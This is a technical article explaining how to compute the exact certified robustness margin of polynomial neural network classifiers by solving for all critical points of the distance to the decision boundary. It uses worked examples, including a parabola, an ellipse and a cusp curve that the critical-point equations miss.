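# Computing the certified robustness radius of a polynomial classifier from all critical points of the distance to its decision boundary

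## Classifiers, decision boundaries and certified radii

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as benign or malignant for tissue measurements. A small change to an input can change its class. The robustness margin at an input is the distance to the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes, and a certified radius is a distance within which the class provably stays the same. For large neural networks, computing the margin usually takes too much computation, so researchers settle for bounds on it. If the classifier consists of polynomials, however, the candidates for the nearest point, apart from some exceptional ones, solve a system of polynomial equations, and numerical methods can find all the solutions. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) base a certification procedure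 on this fact and study what determines how much computation it requires.

### Scores and small changes

A classifier's input is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point x in n-dimensional space. For example, a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The classifier computes a numerical score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The test point, ξ, is the input whose robustness is in question. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the predicted class ties with another for the highest score, and the robustness margin, γ, is the Euclidean distance from ξ to that boundary. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "margin" for the difference between two scores.

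Interest in γ comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. For every network they studied, they found changes too slight to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Testing with random noise therefore gives little idea of γ, which depends on the single worst direction.

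### Attacks, certificates and exact margins

An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the predicted class. If it finds one of length r, the original class must tie with another somewhere on the straight line from ξ to the altered input, because the scores are continuous. The margin γ is therefore at most r. A failed attack gives no bound on γ, because a better search might have succeeded. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about single failed attacks.

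A certificate bounds the margin from below. One common kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If the predicted class leads its rival by 15 points and the lead can shrink by at most 7 points per unit, no perturbation shorter than 15/7 can close the gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of networks designed so that this cap is known in advance and computing a certificate takes no more than one evaluation of the network. It also notes that a certificate of any kind establishes only that the prediction is stable, so a classifier that is wrong at ξ will stay wrong throughout the certified ball.

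The two bounds can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares them on ten handwritten digits, measuring a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel. For networks trained normally or against attacks, the upper bounds from a standard attack were 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds. The attack may have missed a closer adversarial example, or the certificate may be too cautious.

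One way to narrow the gap is to ask a yes-or-no verifier about one radius after another. Bosman, Berger and colleagues do this with a form of binary search in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, again measuring a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate. The search grid and the verifier's time limit restrict how tightly they can bracket the radius, and for some of their larger networks complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results. An exact margin needs no bracket, because it is itself the largest radius that can be certified at ξ, and no attack can succeed with a shorter perturbation.

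### The linear case

For one family of classifiers the exact margin takes a line of arithmetic. Let the difference between two classes' scores be w·x + b, where w is a fixed list of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The boundary is then flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. Moving x by a distance r changes w·x by at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and only a move parallel to w achieves that much. The shortest move that cancels the difference at ξ therefore has length

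γ = |w·ξ + b| / ‖w‖.

If w = (3, 4), b = 5 and ξ = (2, 1), the score difference at ξ is 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 and the length of w is 5, so the margin is 15/5 = 3. The nearest boundary point is ξ − (15/25)w = (0.2, −1.4), where the difference is 0.6 − 5.6 + 5 = 0. An attack that changed only the first coordinate would have to lower it by 5, which gives a valid but loose upper bound on the margin. A certificate that bounded the rate of change by 3 + 4 = 7, instead of the true rate of 5, would give a lower bound of 15/7, or about 2.1. With more than two classes, one applies the formula to each rival class and keeps the smallest distance, as *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) did for linear classifiers.

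The formula works because the perpendicular to the boundary is parallel to w everywhere, so the direction of the shortest path from ξ is known before the nearest point is found. On a curved boundary the perpendicular direction changes from point to point, so finding the direction from ξ generally requires already knowing the nearest point. A few curved shapes, such as spheres, have enough symmetry to avoid this problem.

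The linear formula can overestimate the margin, even when the boundary is a parabola. Let the score difference be x₂ − x₁² and let ξ = (0, 3). At ξ the difference is 3 and its gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase) is (0, 1), so the formula gives a distance of 3, straight down to the boundary point (0, 0). The segment from ξ to (0, 0) meets the parabola at a right angle, but (0, 0) is not the nearest boundary point. A boundary point (t, t²) lies at squared distance t² + (t² − 3)² = t⁴ − 5t² + 9 from ξ, which is smallest at t² = 5/2, where it equals 2.75. The true margin is therefore √2.75, about 1.66, and 3 is not a valid certified radius.

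DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed for curved boundaries, repeats the linear step until the class changes. On this parabola it would reach (0, 0) at once and stop. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, although in their experiments it found smaller ones than the earlier methods they tested.

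### Networks whose scores are polynomials

A neural network alternates between two operations. The first computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. The second applies an activation function to each sum separately. Without this function, the network would be a linear classifier. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear rather than polynomial.

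A polynomial network has polynomial activations. Alexandr and colleagues use the activation t^d, with the same whole number d in every hidden layer. Weighted sums and whole-number powers of polynomials are polynomials, so every score is a polynomial in the input. Each hidden layer multiplies the degree by at most d, so s hidden layers give scores of degree at most d^s.

One of their examples has two inputs, two hidden units, two classes and d = 2. The hidden units compute

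h₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)² and h₂ = (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)²,

and the two scores are 2h₁ + h₂ + 2 and h₁ + 2h₂ + 1. Multiplying out the squares gives

- first score: 11x₁² + 14x₁x₂ + 9x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 3
- second score: 19x₁² + 16x₁x₂ + 6x₂² + 12x₁ + 4x₂ + 3

At the input (1, 0) the scores are 20 and 34, and the network predicts the second class. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the boundary polynomial,

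B(x) = −8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂,

and the curve B = 0, a hyperbola, is the decision boundary. A network with more classes has one such polynomial for each pair.

The simplest Lipschitz certificates use a single bound on how fast the score changes over the whole input space. No such bound exists for a polynomial of degree two or more, because its gradient is unbounded. The certifier instead has to choose a bounded region and use a bound that holds there.

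### Why anyone builds them

The main practical reason is privacy. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. For example, a hospital could send an encrypted scan and receive an encrypted diagnosis. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes software that translates ordinary programs, including small trained networks, into programs that run on encrypted data. Unless someone breaks the encryption, the server gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or the intermediate values.

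As Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, CKKS, the homomorphic encryption scheme most often used for neural networks, offers only addition, multiplication and the rotation of a list of numbers. A ReLU has to compare a number with zero, which CKKS cannot do directly, so designers replace it with a polynomial. They have reason to keep the polynomial's degree low, because successive multiplications use up a limited supply of levels, and renewing the supply takes a slow operation called bootstrapping.

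Squaring is the nonlinear activation that takes the least computation. Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*, replaced the ReLUs of networks with one hidden layer by a quadratic. Under encryption, the activation step ran 3.7 to 4.1 times faster than with a standard degree-7 approximation, and the whole computation ran 1.18 to 1.68 times faster. According to Njungle and Kinsy (2025), *Activate Me!*, the practice goes back to CryptoNets, a 2016 Microsoft Research system that used squares and reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits. In their own experiments, they found squares better suited to LeNet-5, a shallow network, which reached 99.4% accuracy at 128 seconds per image. They judged ReLU approximations more suitable for the 20-layer ResNet-20.

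Newer systems have made both options much faster. *DuetFHE* (2026) reports that a ResNet-20 with square activations classified two small colour photographs under encryption in about 0.65 seconds on one graphics card. *NPUFHE* (2026) reports results for the other option, with a degree-59 polynomial in each activation. Classification took 9.87 seconds per image on a different kind of chip, and accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 92.41% without encryption.

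These networks are far larger than anything an exact algebraic method could handle. A 20-layer network needs roughly 19 squarings in a row, and 19 squarings can produce scores of degree 2¹⁹, or 524,288. The test network in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) is closer to the scale such a method could handle. It has 30 inputs, two layers of squares and two classes, which would suit a well-known set of breast cancer measurements, and its scores have degree at most 4.

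Encryption is also a reason to certify the polynomial network itself rather than the ReLU network it may have replaced. Li and colleagues warn that replacing trained ReLUs with squares can move the decision boundary substantially, so a radius proved for the old boundary does not carry over to the new one. Fitted polynomials follow the ReLU only over a chosen range and grow without bound outside it. Kern and colleagues found that small perturbations could push up to 47% of ordinary inputs to one image classifier out of range and ruin the output. An exact margin for the polynomial accounts for such failures wherever they change the class, but not for the small random error that CKKS adds to every result.

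### From evasion to distance

The idea of keeping data far from a boundary is older than adversarial examples. Support vector machines, from the 1990s, choose the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Research on attacks turned to distance only later. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, preprint of a 2013 paper), Biggio and colleagues had the attacker look for a confident misclassification within a limited amount of change. They rejected the strategy of only just crossing the boundary because the defender could thwart it by shifting the threshold a little.

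Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and minimised the length of the perturbation needed to produce it, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. They called the exact minimum hard to compute and approximated it. Two years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined robustness at a point as the minimum perturbation length. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats attack and certification as two problems about the same distance.

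Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) observed in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that existing attacks gave no estimate of how far their answers were from the true minimum. They proved such an estimate for inputs close enough to a sufficiently regular boundary. They dropped the limits on pixel values, which is safe for certification because allowing more perturbations cannot increase the minimum, so it is still a valid radius for real images. Alexandr and colleagues also drop these limits, and they aim to compute the exact minimum for polynomial networks.

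### The computation in outline

Let c be the class that the network predicts at ξ. For each rival class the procedure has four steps.

1. State the distance problem: among all points x with B(x) = 0, where B is the boundary polynomial for c and the rival, find the one closest to ξ.
2. Write its critical-point equations, which require that x lie on B = 0 and that the line from x to ξ meet the boundary at a right angle. With one extra unknown, the multiplier λ, this makes n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns.
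3. Find all the solutions, complex ones included, by homotopy continuation, a numerical method that starts from a similar system with known solutions and follows each of them as it deforms the system into the one of interest.
4. Discard the solutions that are not real and keep the one nearest to ξ.

The margin is the smallest distance over all the rivals, provided that the equations have not missed a closer boundary point. They can miss points where the gradient of B vanishes, so those points need a separate check.

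For the parabola with ξ = (0, 3), the third step returns three points, all real: (0, 0) at distance 3, and a pair at x₁ = ±√2.5 at distance 1.66. A search that stops at the first critical point it finds may return (0, 0), which is not the nearest. With the complete list, a single comparison of distances identifies the nearest pair.

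## Stating the margin as a distance minimisation problem

With two classes, the decision boundary is the set where B = 0. With three or more, the predicted class can also tie with a rival at an input where a third class outscores both. Such a tie does not affect the prediction, so it is not part of the decision boundary. A full statement of the distance problem therefore has to compare every class's score with that of the predicted class. Alexandr and colleagues prove that most of these comparisons can be dropped without changing the margin.

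### The margin for k classes

Let the scores be f₁, …, f_k, all continuous functions of the input x, and let c be the class that the classifier predicts at ξ. Assume that c's score at ξ is strictly higher than every other. For a rival class c′, the active boundary A(c′) consists of the inputs at which c and c′ tie and no class scores higher:

A(c′) = { x : f_c(x) = f_c′(x), and f_i(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every other class i }.

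The decision boundary is the union of these sets over the k − 1 rivals, and the robustness margin is

γ = the minimum, over all rivals c′, of the distance from ξ to A(c′).

Because the scores are continuous, the decision boundary is closed, so if it is nonempty, it contains a point nearest to ξ. The margin is the distance to that point, and it is positive because ξ is not on the boundary.

There is usually no nearest input with a different prediction, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) point out in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*. Suppose the prediction changes as a single number x increases past 1. The inputs 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001 all get the new class, and for each of them there is another that is closer to 1. The margin is therefore measured to the point they approach, x = 1, where the two classes tie.

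*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly larger boundary, which includes every input at which any two classes tie for the highest score, even if c is not one of them. The distance from ξ is the same. Since c has the highest score at ξ, the straight line from ξ to a tie between two classes that both outscore c must first cross a point where c itself ties for the highest score.

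### What the margin guarantees

The margin exceeds ε exactly when c has the strictly highest score at every input at distance at most ε from ξ. To see why, let L(x) be c's lead at x, meaning f_c(x) minus the highest rival score. The lead is continuous, positive where c alone has the highest score, and zero exactly on the decision boundary.

Suppose that γ > ε but some input x within distance ε of ξ has L(x) ≤ 0. Since the lead L is continuous and positive at ξ, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is zero somewhere on the segment from ξ to x. That point is on the decision boundary and within ε of ξ, which contradicts γ > ε. Conversely, if L is positive throughout the ball of radius ε around ξ, the ball contains no boundary point, so the nearest one is more than ε away.

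If ε equals γ, every input strictly closer than ε still gets class c, but at least one input at distance exactly ε is a tie. The prediction there depends on how the software breaks ties. Whether γ counts as a certified radius is then a matter of convention. Alexandr and colleagues certify the open ball, which leaves out its surface, so the tie does no harm. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) include the edge of the neighbourhood and require c's score to be strictly higher than every rival's, so a tie on the edge makes verification fail. (They measure a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate.)

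Verification software usually searches for a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition's specifications describe a counterexample, and that a tool proves a property by showing that no input fits the description. For robustness, a counterexample is an input at which any other class wins. Whether a tie also counts depends on whether the inequality is strict. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, a paper on the competition's query language, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give a sample query for an input at which one output is less than or equal to another. If the first output is c's score, a tie is a counterexample.

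The edge of the ball is also unreliable in practice, because rounding can break an exact tie either way. Solvers often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, as Roy and colleagues note, but the network normally runs with rounded numbers.

Searching only within a fixed ε can also hide how close the boundary is. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested this on a network that tells ships from planes. For one image, a standard search for an adversarial example within distance 0.5 returned one at distance 0.494, although there was a boundary point at distance 0.178. For another image, the nearest boundary point they found was at distance 2.14, so a search within 0.5 would have found nothing and given no estimate of the actual distance. They found both boundary points by minimising the distance directly, but could not be sure that these were the closest, because the problem can have several local minima.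 The several solvers they ran almost always agreed, but for fewer than 5% of the images some solvers found a closer boundary point than others.

### Active boundary and tie set

For each rival c′, the full problem is to minimise the squared distance ‖x − ξ‖² subject to

- f_c(x) = f_c′(x), and
- f_i(x) ≤ f_c(x) for each of the other k − 2 classes i.

Squaring the distance makes it a polynomial and does not change which point is nearest. Without the k − 2 inequalities, x can be any point of the tie set T(c′), where c and c′ have equal scores, whatever the scores of the other classes. This is the set B = 0 for the pair, which contains the active boundary A(c′) and can be much larger.

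An example with one input and three classes shows the difference. Let f₁ = 0, f₂ = 2x − 4 and f₃ = x − 1, and let ξ = 0.

| x | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −1 | class 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | classes 1 and 3 tie |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | class 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | classes 2 and 3 tie |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | class 2 |

The classifier predicts class 1 at ξ. Class 1 ties with class 2 only at x = 2, where class 3 has a higher score of 1, so this tie is inactive. Class 1 ties with class 3 at x = 1, where class 2 has a lower score of −2, so this tie is active and the margin is 1.

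Ignoring the inequalities and taking the nearer of the two ties would still have given the right answer here, because the active tie is at distance 1 and the inactive tie is at distance 2.

### Why third classes can be left out

This holds beyond the example. Let ρ be the smallest distance from ξ to any of the tie sets T(c′), with no conditions on third classes. If c has the strictly highest score at ξ, then ρ = γ (Alexandr et al., Proposition 2.1).

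Every active tie is a tie, so the nearest tie is at least as close as the nearest active tie. This gives ρ ≤ γ, which is one half of the claim.

For the other half, if there are no ties, both distances are infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let p be a tie between c and some rival c′, at distance ρ from ξ. There are two cases.

1. No class outscores c at p. Then p is on the active boundary, and γ ≤ ρ.
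2. Some third class ℓ outscores c at p. Follow the straight segment x(t) = ξ + t(p − ξ) from t = 0 to t = 1, and let g(t) be c's score minus ℓ's score at x(t). At ξ the difference g is positive, because c is the strict winner there. At p it is negative. So g is zero at some t strictly between 0 and 1, and at that point c ties with ℓ. Its distance from ξ is tρ, which is less than ρ. But ρ was the smallest distance to any tie, so this case cannot occur.

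Therefore ρ = γ. In the example, the segment from 0 to the inactive tie at x = 2 crosses the tie with class 3 at x = 1.

A three-way tie at p falls under the first possibility. The third class's score equals c's there but does not exceed it, so p is active for both rivals and the result of Alexandr and colleagues still holds. Their proof does not treat this case separately.

Three-way ties affect whether the inequalities should be strict. In the earlier paper *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) required every third class to score strictly lower than the two that tie. If f₂ in the example is changed to 2x − 2, all three classes score 0 at x = 1. The classifier predicts class 2 just beyond 1, so the margin is 1. With strict inequalities, however, x = 1 would not count as a tie for either rival, and since there are no other ties with class 1, the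 computed margin would be infinite. Their later paper avoids this problem by allowing equality.

Hein and Andriushchenko's earlier formulation, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), leads to the same conclusion. They look for the shortest perturbation after which the best rival scores at least as high as c. The best rival does so exactly when some rival does, so the problem splits into one problem per rival, with no comparison between rivals. For each rival, the nearest solution is a tie, because the segment from ξ to any point where the rival is strictly ahead crosses a tie first. The smallest of these distances is therefore ρ. It is also γ, because the best rival scores at least as high as c exactly when L(x) ≤ 0, and the nearest such input is on the decision boundary.

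Hein and Andriushchenko also let the user restrict the perturbed input, for example to pixel values between 0 and 1. The segment argument still works if ξ satisfies the restriction and the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, as a box of pixel values does.

### Where the proposition stops

The two distances agree only after one takes the minimum over all rivals. For a single rival they can be very different. In the example, the tie set for class 2 is at distance 2, but the active boundary between classes 1 and 2 is empty because class 2, which wins for large x, takes over from class 3. Finding the nearest active tie with one particular class therefore requires keeping the inequalities. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary needed them because they proposed computing a separate nearest tie for each of the other classes.

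The distinction also affects training. To make networks more robust, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, penalise a correctly classified training example for each rival class whose tie set is closer than a target distance, even if a third class scores higher at the tie. They then either take the largest penalty or sum them. The largest penalty comes from the nearest tie, so by Proposition 2.1 it would depend on the true margin if the distances were exact, but they use a linear approximation. The sum can also include penalties for inactive ties, which are not on the decision boundary.

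The assumption about ξ also matters. If c ties for the highest score at ξ, both distances are zero, so the proposition holds but no positive radius can be certified. If another class outscores c at ξ, the proposition can be false. Suppose the correct class for ξ = 0 in the example is class 2, and we want the distance the input must move before class 2 has or ties for the highest score. Class 2 first ties with another class at x = 2, but class 3 scores higher there, and class 2 does not reach the highest score until x = 3. The distance to the nearest tie is therefore 2, while the distance we want is 3. So c must be the class that the classifier predicts at ξ, whether or not that prediction is correct.

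### The saving in equations

The critical-point equations have one multiplier for each constraint. The full problem for one rival has n coordinates, one multiplier for the tie and k − 2 for the inequalities, so there are n + k − 1 unknowns and the same number of equations. Dropping the inequalities leaves n + 1 of each. For 8 inputs and 10 classes, this reduces the system from 17 equations to 9. With two classes there are no inequalities, so the two systems are the same.

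The number of potential solutions falls much more steeply. Each inequality adds an equation that holds if either the third class ties with c or its multiplier is zero, so solving the full system means considering every combination of third classes that might join the tie. The Bézout bound, a standard upper limit on the number of isolated complex solutions, is the product of the equations' degrees. If the scores have degree D, each inequality adds an equation of degree D + 1, so the k − 2 inequalities multiply the bound by (D + 1)^(k−2). For quadratic scores and 10 classes, this factor is 3⁸ = 6,561. Alexandr and colleagues call the full system computationally prohibitive in practice, but note that it can be of interest in some cases.

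One still has to solve a system for every rival class. In the three-class example, solving only for class 2 would give an incorrect radius of 2, twice the margin.

The inequalities can still be used to check the result. By Proposition 2.1, no class can outscore c at the nearest tie. If a third class does so at the point a solver returns, the solver has missed a closer tie. For example, a solver that missed the solution at x = 1 would return x = 2, and evaluating f₃ there would reveal the mistake. The check takes little computation, but it cannot catch every error, because when a solver misses the nearest tie, the nearest one it does find may also be active.

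### Ties that change nothing, and classes that never tie

A tie can be active without changing the prediction. Take two classes and one input variable, with B(x) = (x − 1)²(3 − x) and ξ = 0. B is positive at ξ, touches zero at x = 1, becomes positive again and turns negative only beyond x = 3. The margin is 1 because x = 1 is a tie, but the prediction does not change until x passes 3.

A certified radius of 1 is correct but conservative here. The same holds in general, because the nearest tie is never further away than the nearest change in the predicted class. Counting ties where the class does not change can therefore only make the radius smaller.

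Conditions on the scores can give a different result for such a tie. Alexandr and colleagues also consider the worst case of c's lead within the open ball, which is zero for B and a radius of 2. A test that accepts any nonnegative lead would therefore accept this radius, even though it exceeds the margin.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not count a point like x = 1 as part of the boundary, and they consider it extremely unlikely to occur. B is zero at that point and positive on all sides, so the point is a local minimum of B and the gradient of B is zero there. The point is therefore singular, and the critical-point equations can miss it.

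Some tie sets are empty. If a network's score difference is B = h₁ + h₂ + 1, where h₁ and h₂ are squares, then B is at least 1 at every real input, so this rival never ties with c. Its distance counts as infinite and does not affect the minimum. If every rival's tie set is empty, the margin is infinite and the network assigns every input to class c. The equation B = 0 may still have complex solutions, as x² + 1 = 0 does, but inputs are real, so these solutions do not limit the radius.

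## Why the nearest boundary point solves a polynomial system

One problem now remains for each rival class: among the points with B(x) = 0, find the one nearest to ξ. If the gradient of B is nonzero at that point, the point satisfies the critical-point equations,

x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0 and B(x) = 0.

Here ∇B(x) is the gradient, the list of B's n partial derivatives at x, and λ is the multiplier. The first equation stands for n equations, one for each coordinate. The partial derivatives of a polynomial are polynomials, so the whole system is polynomial.

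### A growing ball

A ball centred at ξ whose radius grows from zero first touches the boundary at the nearest point, p. A smooth boundary must be tangent to the ball there, because otherwise it would enter the ball and contain points closer to ξ than p. The ball's radius to p is perpendicular to its surface, so the line from ξ to p is also perpendicular to the boundary.

Suppose that ∇B(p) is nonzero. Near p the boundary is then a smooth surface (a curve if n = 2), and its tangent vectors at p are the vectors v with ∇B(p)·v = 0. For each such v, there is a path on the boundary that passes through p with velocity v. The squared distance from ξ changes along this path at the rate 2(p − ξ)·v at p. This rate must be zero because p is the nearest boundary point to ξ. If it were negative, moving forward along the path would lead to closer points, and if it were positive, moving backward would.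 So p − ξ is perpendicular to every such v. Only multiples of ∇B(p) have this property, so p − ξ = −λ∇B(p) for some number λ, which is the first critical-point equation.

Comparing lengths gives |λ| = ‖p − ξ‖ / ‖∇B(p)‖, so a small gradient means a large multiplier.

If B(x) = w·x + b is linear, its gradient is w everywhere. Substituting x = ξ − λw into B(x) = 0 gives the only solution, λ = (w·ξ + b)/‖w‖². The distance from ξ to the boundary is |λ|‖w‖ = |w·ξ + b|/‖w‖, which is the formula for linear classifiers.

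### The same equations from a multiplier

Lagrange's method for minimising a function under a constraint leads to the same system. One forms

L(x, λ) = ½‖x − ξ‖² + λB(x)

and sets all its partial derivatives to zero. The derivatives with respect to the coordinates of x give x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0, and the derivative with respect to λ gives B(x) = 0. The factor ½ only cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. Alexandr and colleagues subtract the two scores in the opposite order, which changes the sign of λ and nothing else.

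It is also possible to do without λ. In *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety*, Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013) express the condition that x − ξ and ∇B(x) are parallel through determinants. With two inputs there is one such equation,

(x₁ − ξ₁) ∂B/∂x₂ − (x₂ − ξ₂) ∂B/∂x₁ = 0.

Without a multiplier, requiring the gradient to be parallel to the line from the input to the boundary point takes n(n − 1)/2 equations for n inputs. For 8 inputs that is 28 equations, far more than the number of unknowns. The version with a multiplier always has as many equations as unknowns, which suits homotopy continuation, but the two versions differ at singular points.

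### An ellipse solved by hand

Let B = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 and ξ = (1/2, 0). One hidden layer of squares can produce this B. The boundary is an ellipse that extends 2 units from the origin horizontally and 1 unit vertically. The gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂), so the equations are

- x₁ − 1/2 + 2λx₁ = 0
- x₂ + 8λx₂ = 0
- x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 = 0

The second equation factors as x₂(1 + 8λ) = 0, which leaves two cases. If x₂ = 0, the third equation gives x₁ = 2 or x₁ = −2. If λ = −1/8, the first equation gives x₁ = 2/3, and the third then gives x₂² = 8/9, so x₂ is about ±0.943.

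| Critical point | λ | Distance from ξ | Distance compared with nearby boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 0.943) | −1/8 | 0.957 | smallest |
| (2/3, −0.943) | −1/8 | 0.957 | smallest |
| (2, 0) | −3/8 | 1.5 | largest |
| (−2, 0) | −5/8 | 2.5 | largest |

The margin is √(11/12), or about 0.957. Two boundary points lie at this distance, but the tie doesn't affect the radius. Brandt and Weinstein (2019) use the same ellipse to illustrate such ties in *Voronoi Cells in Metric Algebraic Geometry of Plane Curves*. The test points with more than one nearest boundary point are those on the horizontal axis between −3/2 and 3/2.

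As on the parabola, a search that follows the gradient of B from ξ would miss the nearest points, because it would stay on the horizontal axis and could find nothing closer than (2, 0).

### Minima, maxima and saddles

The derivation used only the fact that the distance has zero rate of change along the boundary at the nearest point. Other points share this property, including the farthest point and any point that is nearest or farthest only among its neighbours. With three or more inputs, there can also be saddles, where the distance rises in some directions along the boundary and falls in others.

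Suppose B = x₁² + 4x₂² + 9x₃² − 36 and ξ is at the centre of the ellipsoid B = 0. The critical points are the six ends of the ellipsoid's axes, and they include all three kinds.

- At (0, 0, ±2), the distance has its minimum, 2.
- At (0, ±3, 0), it has saddles at 3. It increases towards the ends of the long axis and decreases towards the ends of the short one.
- At (±6, 0, 0), it has its maximum, 6.

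Even a critical point that is a local minimum may not be the nearest boundary point. In the ellipse example with the test point moved to ξ = (0, 1/2), the point (0, −1) is a strict local minimum at distance 1.5, but (0, 1) is at distance 0.5. A local search that started on the lower half of the ellipse could end at (0, −1), and checking the boundary nearby would not uncover the closer point. A single critical point therefore gives only an upper bound on the margin, as a successful attack does, and does not certify a radius.

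More complicated curves have more critical points. *Beyond Linear Algebra* (2021) describes a plane curve with 16 complex critical points for a typical test point. At three test points, 8, 10 and 12 of them were real, including minima and maxima.

If the boundary has any real points, one of them is nearest to ξ. If that point is smooth, it is on the complete list of solutions. No other real solution can be closer, because every real solution is a boundary point. The smallest distance from ξ to a real solution is therefore the exact distance to the boundary.

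### A nearest point that the equations miss

The condition can fail, for example when B = x₂² − x₁³ and ξ = (−1, 0). Since x₂² cannot be negative, the boundary exists only where x₁ ≥ 0. Its two branches meet at a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. A boundary point with first coordinate x₁ has squared distance (x₁ + 1)² + x₁³ from ξ. This increases with x₁, so the nearest point is the cusp, at distance 1.

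The gradient of B is (−3x₁², 2x₂), and the critical-point equations are

- x₁ + 1 − 3λx₁² = 0
- x₂ + 2λx₂ = 0
- x₂² − x₁³ = 0

At the cusp, the first equation becomes 1 = 0 for every λ, so the cusp is not a solution. The second equation again leaves two cases. If x₂ = 0, then x₁ = 0, which is the cusp. If λ = −1/2, the first equation becomes 3x₁² + 2x₁ + 2 = 0, which has no real solution because its discriminant is 4 − 24 = −20. The system's only solutions are therefore non-real.

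Alexandr and colleagues' certification algorithm starts with an infinite margin and lowers it only when it finds real solutions. With two classes and this B, it would report an infinite margin and certify any radius requested. This is deduced from the published steps, not from running the software. A local optimum must satisfy the equations only if the gradient of B is nonzero there, although Alexandr and colleagues introduce them as conditions that any local optimum satisfies.

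A small polynomial network can have exactly this boundary. The key is the identity

6x₂² + 2 = (x₂ + 1)³ − (x₂ − 1)³,

which produces a square from two cubes. Take three hidden units, h₁ = x₁³, h₂ = (x₂ + 1)³ and h₃ = (x₂ − 1)³, and let the two scores be h₂ and 6h₁ + h₃ + 2. Their difference is 6(x₂² − x₁³), which is zero on the same curve as B. At ξ the scores are 1 and −5, so the network predicts the first class. At (0.1, 0), a distance of 1.1 away, they are 1 and 1.006, and the network predicts the second. The infinite radius would therefore be false.

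Nor does the failure depend on the choice of ξ. Each boundary point has the form (t², t³) for some number t. The squared distance from a test point (a, b) to this point, minus the squared distance from (a, b) to the cusp, is

t²(t⁴ + t² − 2bt − 2a) = t²(t⁴ + (t − b)² − b² − 2a).

If a ≤ −b²/2, this is never negative, so the cusp is a nearest point for every test point on or to the left of a parabola. Brandt and Weinstein give the exact region, which is slightly larger:

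27b⁴ + 128a³ + 72ab² + 32a² + b² + 2a ≤ 0.

They take it from *Voronoi Cells of Varieties* (2018), a study of the regions of space nearest to each point of a curve or surface.

A missed singular point can also lead to a finite radius that is too large. The cardioid (x₁² + x₂² + x₁)² = x₁² + x₂² is a heart-shaped curve with a cusp at the origin, and two layers of squares are enough to represent it as a boundary. For test points inside a smaller cardioid, Draisma and colleagues find only one real critical point, the farthest point on the curve. If ξ = (−1/3, 0), this point is (−2, 0), at distance 5/3, while the cusp is at distance 1/3. Using the smallest distance among the critical points found would therefore make the radius five times too large.

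### Which singular points matter

Whether a singular point can be nearest depends on its shape. For curves in the plane, Brandt and Weinstein describe four cases.

- **Crossing:** two branches cross at an angle. The crossing is nearest only to itself, because the line from any other test point would have to be perpendicular to both branches.
- **Tangency:** two branches touch without crossing at an angle. The test points nearest to the contact point all lie on one line.
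- **Isolated point:** the curve has no other points nearby. Every test point close enough has the isolated point as its nearest boundary point.
- **Cusp:** a two-dimensional region of test points has the cusp as its nearest boundary point.

Missing a cusp can hide a change of class, as the example shows, but missing an isolated point by itself only overstates the margin, because an isolated point is a tie that changes no prediction.

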